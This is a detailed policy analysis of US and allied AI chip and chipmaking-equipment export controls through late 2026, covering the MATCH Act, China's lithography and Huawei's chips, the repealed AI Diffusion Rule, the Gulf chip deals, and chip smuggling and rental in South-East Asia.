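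EUV machines are hard to copy. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only for ASML. Canon and Nikon of Japan never brought an EUV machine to market, and ASML also holds 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines. ASML's light sources come from Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013, which helps give Washington a claim to jurisdiction over machines assembled in the Netherlands.

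### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2019, and none has entered China since. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It defined "advanced" by feature size for processors and working memory, and by number of layers for flash storage. BIS also barred Americans from supporting these factories, so American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers.

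Chinese factories could still buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023, and that year Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment and the Netherlands for its more advanced immersion machines. But DUV lithography dates from 1988, as SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* pointed out, so the governments had to decide which machines were too advanced to sell to China. The Dutch stopped exports of ASML's best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Chinese factories could still get an older model, the NXT:1980Di, which can also make 7-nanometre chips.

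The United States then claimed control over sales of some older models. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two of them, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X. Washington has usually acted first, and its allies have later adopted part of the same rule under their own law.

Chinese companies used the delays to buy more equipment. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee blames rules that banned sales of some machines to particular companies but allowed them to the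 rest of the country.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. The rule covers stacked memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included all the HBM then in production. Today Samsung cannot freely sell China the type of HBM used in Nvidia's H200, even though Nvidia can apply for a licence to sell China the H200 itself, which contains six stacks of it.

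The same package extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The biggest remaining difference between their controls and the American ones is servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain advanced machines in Chinese factories where American companies may not, and this work can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

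### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act, one of the chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill, would give allies a deadline. The text that senators introduced in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), works in steps:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make well enough or in sufficient volume, along with the factories to cut off.
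- Within 150 days, they certify whether each allied supplier has adopted equivalent controls. They can extend this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is making verifiable progress.
- If an ally has not done so, diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm US security, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself.

The bill's list must include every immersion lithography machine and the tools that etch and fill vertical connections through silicon, which memory makers need to build HBM. Some other tools are left off the list if Chinese makers can supply 75 percent of demand with products that a chipmaker elsewhere would willingly use instead of the market leader's. The bill would end sales of listed tools throughout China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. Factories belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC would also lose access to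 other equipment. The bill covers foreign machines with any American content, or with chips presumed to come from American technology, so it would apply to almost every modern machine.

Lawmakers have since softened the bill. Eastland reports that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. The April text already required licences, with a policy of refusing every application, so the change probably removes or weakens that policy. A president who wanted to keep Chinese factories running could then approve the licences.

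ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 20 percent of it from China, according to aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie*. That puts at most about €9 billion a year at risk, and the actual loss would probably be smaller. Foreign-owned factories in China could keep buying, and ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it could offer some of the freed production to other customers. But AI chipmakers mainly want EUV machines, so ASML may not find buyers for all the immersion machines Chinese factories would have bought.

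The Dutch government openly opposes the MATCH Act. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing in November (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should coordinate controls rather than have them imposed, and a French minister promised a European response if companies such as ASML suffer, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

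ChinaTalk compares the dispute with 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to keep working, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. The comparison is imperfect because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years, and the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American jurisdiction over them. But if the Dutch government told ASML to ignore an American order, ASML would have to choose between disobeying its own government and losing its American parts.

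### Could China keep its machines running?

In the short run, the machines already in China matter more than new sales, because they print every advanced chip the country makes. They need constant calibration and spare parts, and some experts think they would become unusable within a year without foreign servicing.

ChinaTalk doubts that a strict servicing ban would shut China's chip factories. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and live in China, so the factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and they usually come from Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements, though their quality is uncertain. Chinese factories have prepared by using independent engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A strict ban would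 therefore probably reduce output and yield without shutting the factories.

A ban on new machines would also cause harm outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs immersion machines to expand that production.

### Subsidies, mandates and Chinese tools

China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By comparison, the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $52.7 billion. The third phase of China's main state chip fund has $47.5 billion, with lithography among its priorities. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment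 for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the domestic market in 2025, according to the country's chip industry association, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The broker Bernstein estimates a smaller rise, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The domestic share has passed 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition but is 18 percent in lithography, where the Chinese machines are mostly for older types of chips and for packaging.

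China began small-scale production of its own immersion lithography machines in 2026, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML delivers around 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machine reportedly resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008, and many of its critical parts come from Japan. A laboratory in Shenzhen also has an EUV prototype that generates light but has not yet produced chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

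AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines much later. One of its methods assumes China will need the same 23 years that the industry took to get from the first commercial EUV consortium, in 1997, to mass production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020. That gives 2038 if China's effort began with its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, or 2044 if it began seriously in 2021. Another method compares China's 2025 prototype with the test machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, and gives 2037 to 2039. The group expects China to have immersion machines in the mid-2030s that can make 7-nanometre chips in volume.

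For EUV, this forecast rests on a single example, ASML, which had to discover which approaches worked. Chinese engineers already know which ones did, and some of them used to work at ASML. They also have more state money than ASML had, and AI to help with software and simulation. They may well beat these dates by several years. Replacing ASML before 2030 is much less likely, because a new machine needs years of testing in working factories, and Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them.

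### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while other estimates ran as high as about 400,000. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the supply of memory also limited production. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the processing, which is enough for 750,000 Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. But Huawei had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. TSMC had also illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how much of Huawei's output SMIC produced.

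Huawei has since announced its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CXMT is expanding in ordinary DRAM, but reliable figures for Chinese HBM output are scarce. Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing a component shortage, according to Inc. Russia.

The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H200. In September 2026 Huawei brought its successor, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. On Huawei's figures the 960DT performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of

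2,000 × 8 = 16,000,

about the same as the H200, which Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Nvidia's newest chip, the VR200, is almost nine times as fast as the 960DT in training with 4-bit numbers. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. It claims to have deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 chips. But Huawei admits that it cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand.

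DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. On paper, they would have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, roughly 40 times that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027, and DeepSeek may be one of them. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek still trains on Nvidia chips and uses Chinese ones mainly to run finished models.

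### Faster self-reliance and a wider gap

CSIS concludes that the "principal effect" of the controls has been to speed up China's adoption of domestic chips and equipment. McGuire concludes that the controls are working, because Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. His forecast deliberately favours Huawei by assuming that its output in 2025 is twice the highest public estimates and grows rapidly afterwards.

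| Year | Nvidia chips (millions) | Huawei chips (millions) | Huawei's number as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 | 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 | 4 | 40% | 2% |

Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in the number of chips but losing ground in total computing power, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. The new roadmap changes this only a little. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s in 2027. If it made only 960DTs instead, its share would double to about 4 percent. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, so China's position is somewhat better than Huawei's. These assumptions would have to be very wrong for the gap to close.

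China sought self-reliance in chips long before 2022. It founded the state lithography company SMEE in 2002, began large subsidies in 2014, and set a goal in Made in China 2025 of meeting 70 percent of chip demand at home. But its toolmakers lacked customers, because Chinese chipmakers preferred better foreign equipment until they feared losing it. SMEE built a prototype of a more advanced DUV machine in 2011 but has sold almost none, and domestic tools had only 10 to 15 percent of the Chinese market before the controls tightened. Some of the chipmakers' fear came from earlier US action, such as cutting Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the Chinese government has since added its own purchasing mandates. CSIS probably credits the 2022 controls with too much of the change, but it is hard to explain the sudden growth in demand for domestic tools without them.

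Both readings can be true, because Chinese suppliers can take a larger share of a market that has too few chips, and the shortage helps them do it. TrendForce's forecast that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026 is compatible with Huawei producing 4 percent as much as Nvidia. The disagreement is about how long the gap will last. CSIS warns that any advantage may be short-lived, while McGuire's figures stop in 2027. If lithography holds China back into the 2030s, the United States will have gained a lead of many years but also created stronger competitors in the other chipmaking tools.

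The effects of tighter controls would depend on the tool. Banning immersion machines would hurt China because it has no good substitute for them, but banning etching or deposition tools would send more customers to Chinese companies that are nearly ready to supply them. The MATCH Act would have both effects to some extent.

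## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the bilateral deals that followed

BIS aimed its early chip controls at China and at countries that might pass chips on to China. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS extended the controls worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies, and capped the number that most other countries could buy. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, and has since negotiated access with one government at a time. Its main deals so far are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

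### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

BIS called the rule the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Under the text archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies based in 18 allied countries could buy chips for use in those countries without an individual licence, once they had certified that they would not pass them on. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. BIS would presume denial of licences for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, even if the buyer was a subsidiary in a third country. About 120 countries fell between these two groups, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. They included Poland, Israel, India and the Gulf states.

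Each middle-group country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 50,000 chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), so it allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. It allowed only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s. A government that gave Washington assurances could get up to twice that limit.

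The allowance was small by the standards of 2026. Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi, was due to start running its first 200 megawatts that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. At the B200's speed, their total would be

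100,000 × 36,000 = 3.6 billion TPP,

more than four times what a whole country could buy in three years.

But the country limit did not apply to companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these "validated end users" had separate allowances. A vetted company could install 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in one country at the start of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. The first stage of Stargate UAE would have fitted within one company's allowance for the end of 2026. Small buyers could also get up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The country limit therefore mostly constrained large buyers that could not or would not meet BIS's conditions.

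American and allied companies could apply for a single approval covering data centres everywhere except embargoed countries. In return they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

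### The control on model weights

The rule contained the first US export control on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the number needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the United States and the allied countries. American and allied companies could store weights in their own data centres in middle-group countries if the centres met BIS's security standards.

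A new foreign direct product rule extended the controls on model weights to models made abroad. If a French company trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The customer could still have used the model over the internet, which BIS did not restrict.

BIS exempted published model weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one, because restricting a model achieves little when an equally good one is freely available. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a model better than any already published.

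Limits on chips would not have kept such training out of the middle group. 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. BIS therefore also required vetted companies to get permission before training models above the threshold outside the United States and the allied countries, or for customers based outside them.

The control on AI model weights never took effect. In June 2026, the United States restricted access to particular AI models through an order to a single company.

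### Safeguards as the price of access

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had proposed that an international agency certify how countries regulate frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the best chips. The Diffusion Rule similarly tied access to chips to safety standards, but the US government set those standards and applied them mainly to companies. They were also narrower, because BIS wanted to stop the theft and misuse of chips and weights and did not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities.

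Vetted companies faced demanding security standards. A company's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and pass an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Former employees of the Chinese government or armed forces could not enter unescorted, and the company had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. It also had to give BIS a count of its chips twice a year. Companies approved for a single country had to show they could prove the chips were still in that country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

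For model weights, BIS set requirements according to how fast a thief could copy them. If data could leave through a connection quickly enough to carry off the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, closely checked interface. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit would be

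10¹² ÷ 15.8 million = about 63,000 bytes a second,

far slower than a home internet connection.

Companies also had to make sure nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression. This requirement could have been awkward for several governments in the middle group, including those in the Gulf.

### Why the rule lasted four months

The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group. The European Commission objected that the rule would divide the single market, and said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The government of Poland, a NATO ally, also protested. A Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by building in Germany, because the exemption for allies depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it used the chips.

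Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken America's lead without making the country safer, and would control technology already found in gaming computers. The gaming complaint was weak, since the rule let companies sell chips not meant for data centres to middle-group countries without a licence. The commercial objection was stronger, because even vetted customers faced a cap, and countries that expected to need more chips after 2027 could not know how many they would get.

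BIS defended the rule as a three-year plan that would give companies predictability while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. Critics replied that countries short of American chips would buy from China. Large-scale purchases were unlikely soon, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese customers. The risk was greater over a decade, and governments that Washington had publicly ranked below their neighbours would have had another reason to find other suppliers.

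The Trump administration gave similar reasons for cancelling the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The cancellation also caused confusion about older controls. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that Chinese companies anywhere in the world still needed a licence for advanced chips, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. In November it announced a further rule against Chinese companies' use of chips overseas, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI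 chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

### The Gulf deals

On 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, leads the consortium building it.

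Later in 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a fast Blackwell chip. The two countries' terms then diverged. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) explains that Saudi Arabia has a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE now has a standing place in the regulations.

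In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies. Sellers still need a licence to send top AI chips to most buyers in the UAE. The exceptions are government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

The exception expires for G42 and Core42 in early April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the date as 6 April, while the clause quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives them until 10 April. The rule doesn't define a US company. Becoming one could mean a new headquarters, an American parent or different shareholders. Export control lawyers interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become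 a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a requirement.

Qatar's deal is much larger. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department announced a "Super Intelligence Partnership" that allows exports worth tens of billions of dollars, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that the deal covers 300,000 chips, of which up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company. A week later Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030.

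The table compares these approvals with the Diffusion Rule's allowances. It assumes that every chip in the deals is as fast as a B200. The GB300 is faster, and Qatar may get newer chips, so the figures for the deals are probably too low.

| Allowance or approval | Chips | TPP (billions) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 rule: one country, 2025–2027 | – | 0.79 | 50,000 |
| 2025 rule: one country with government assurances | – | 1.58 | 100,000 |
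| 2025 rule: one vetted company in one country, 2027 | – | 5.06 | 320,000 |
| G42 or Humain, 2025 | 35,000 | 1.26 | 80,000 |
| QAI, 2026 | 100,000 | 3.6 | 230,000 |
| Qatar in total, 2026 | 300,000 | 10.8 | 680,000 |

On these assumptions, the Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42, Humain and QAI to buy the same chips by 2027 if BIS had vetted them. The American share of the Qatar deal would probably have fitted within the rule's 7 percent limit as well. By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American owners have capacity equivalent to roughly 14 million H100s, and 7 percent of that is about a million. The full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would have been far too big. For the volumes approved so far, the main change since 2025 is what the US government asks for in return.

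Deliveries are harder to establish than approvals, because the department does not normally publish its licensing decisions. Microsoft, which had its own licences, said in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, or about 7,000 H100s. In late October 2026, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were not yet running, but its builders expected to switch them on before the end of the year. Qatar's approval was less than two weeks old in early December, so few if any of those chips can have arrived by then.

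### The exports programme and Pax Silica

The administration also wants to promote exports of complete AI systems. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", in the words of the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The Commerce Department launched it in October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government promotes the ones it selects. The packages must still comply with export controls.

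Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The department had 14 working days to check that a proposal was complete and 60 days to decide, so even the last applicants could expect an answer by late September (Federal Register, 2026). The department wanted a "menu" of packages to offer allies (CyberScoop, *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*).

Officials have described the purpose in different ways. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the United States wanted to help countries achieve "meaningful AI sovereignty" and was not "imposing global standards", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. That is hard to reconcile with an order to spread American standards worldwide. A country that buys its chips, cloud and models from one American group also gives Washington more to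 withhold later.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a looser grouping. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Several of these countries were in the middle group of the 2025 rule. Joining gives them a political standing that the rule denied them, but does not entitle them to chips.

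### A published rule or a private bargain

The Diffusion Rule let a company in Warsaw or Nairobi work out how many chips it could buy and what it would have to do to get more. Under bilateral deals, the company has to wait for its government to negotiate, or apply for a licence if it needs one. Even the UAE, which has the best terms in the Gulf, waited 14 months for its May 2025 agreement to become a regulation, and then got nine months of licence-free chips for G42, which is less time than it takes to build and pay for a data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found in January 2026 that Washington had not settled what its chip controls were ultimately for, which makes the next deal hard to predict.

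The Diffusion Rule was less dependable than it looked. BIS could revoke a company's status if its government's agreement with Washington broke down, and a new president cancelled the whole system before it started. Because only one party supported the rule, it could not give companies much certainty beyond the next election.

Private deals give Washington more leverage than the 2025 rule, which offered every middle-group country the same exchange of chips for safeguards. The UAE has promised matching investment in American AI infrastructure in return for its chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in a July rule. The rule also cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Washington can use the April deadline to ask for more, perhaps including a stake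 in G42.

The UAE also has leverage. Its investors own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft is a shareholder in G42. If G42 became an American company, it would lose much of its appeal to foreign governments. It sells computing power that they can keep under their own control, but US police with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to seek a renewal than to restructure G42. As the two sides exchange more, it becomes harder for Washington to withdraw the chips on security grounds, because it could also lose investment and military cooperation.

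Bargaining also makes improper influence harder to rule out. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the deal affected the chip approvals. They promised to investigate if they won Congress, and they won it in November.

The deals may still include strong security conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS cited Emirati commitments to protect American technology, and an American export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities against smuggling. Limiting access to named companies also makes it easier to see who is responsible for the chips. But the 2025 rule's requirements for audits, staff checks and human rights were public, so anyone could use them to judge whether a company complied. Without comparable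 detail about the Gulf agreements, Congress and other governments have to rely on the administration's assurances.

In 2025 BIS required data centres to have guards, windowless server rooms and protection against tampering, but it did not plan for wartime attacks. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the affected zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked another Amazon site, in Bahrain, because it helped American military intelligence.

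## Smuggled and rented chips in South-East Asia

Apart from licensed sales, Chinese companies have gained access to restricted chips in two ways, diversion and remote access. Diversion, which breaks US law, means buying chips for a permitted use and passing them to a buyer or country barred from having them. Remote access means renting chips in a foreign data centre and using them over the internet, which US rules largely allowed until 19 November 2026. Both have happened mainly through Singapore and Malaysia, which have many data centres and could import most AI chips without a US licence until that date.

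### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so the estimates are rough. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, they had the processing speed of

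140,000 × 15,800 ÷ 2,370 = about 930,000 H20s.

Nvidia was then legally selling hundreds of thousands of H20s to China, so by the median estimate smugglers may have supplied about as much processing power as its legal sales did. By the low estimate they supplied the equivalent of 67,000 H20s, which would have made little difference. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of the smuggled chips were older and slower than the H100.

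The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. Assuming each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that is about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year if the pace continued.

Prosecutions give a minimum estimate of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. At the same assumed price, those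 servers would contain 50,000 chips. If most of them reached China, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range is too low, though the allegations also cover 2025.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they made false statements about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. Lying to a supplier can be a crime under Singapore law, even though breaking a US export rule is not.

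### Renting instead of buying

For years BIS advised companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that cloud companies relied widely on this advice. A Chinese developer that could not import H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

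In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Chinese companies still needed a licence to own such chips abroad, but BIS (2026) said in its guidance of 31 May that bona fide data centres following the rules did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

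Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures reported by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China lost a quarter of its capacity this way, it would have to increase domestic capacity by a third to replace it, and Huawei already cannot meet existing demand. The 2027 forecast will be too high if the new US rule works.

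It is often unclear whether a particular company used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no company may sell to China. Nobody has independently confirmed this. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, and Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of the scheme described. Even if DePue is right about the chips, the developers may have rented them abroad, which would usually have been legal at the time. His claim would then be evidence of a gap in the rules rather than of the poor enforcement that allows smuggling.

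### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, has run a large rental business. It provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, including some in Malaysia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its US compliance obligations extremely seriously.

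Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025. The inquiry concerns possible false declarations about servers. Singapore learned of BIS's interest only around June, when BIS wanted to check on chips already shipped, according to its digital minister, Josephine Teo, in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Investigators sought information from Super Micro, which they believe was involved in the transactions, but Teo said they received very little. Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

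Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. Nvidia's lawyers may not have caused the transfer, since a suspected crime would normally go to prosecutors anyway. But Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for about another year, so US companies could keep dealing with it under the ordinary rules.

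The politics changed on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Jensen Huang. China rejects the report. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and BIS issued its remote access rule on 16 November. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied directors, and BIS added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List the same day. The reinstatement strengthened support in Congress for putting chip controls in the defence bill.

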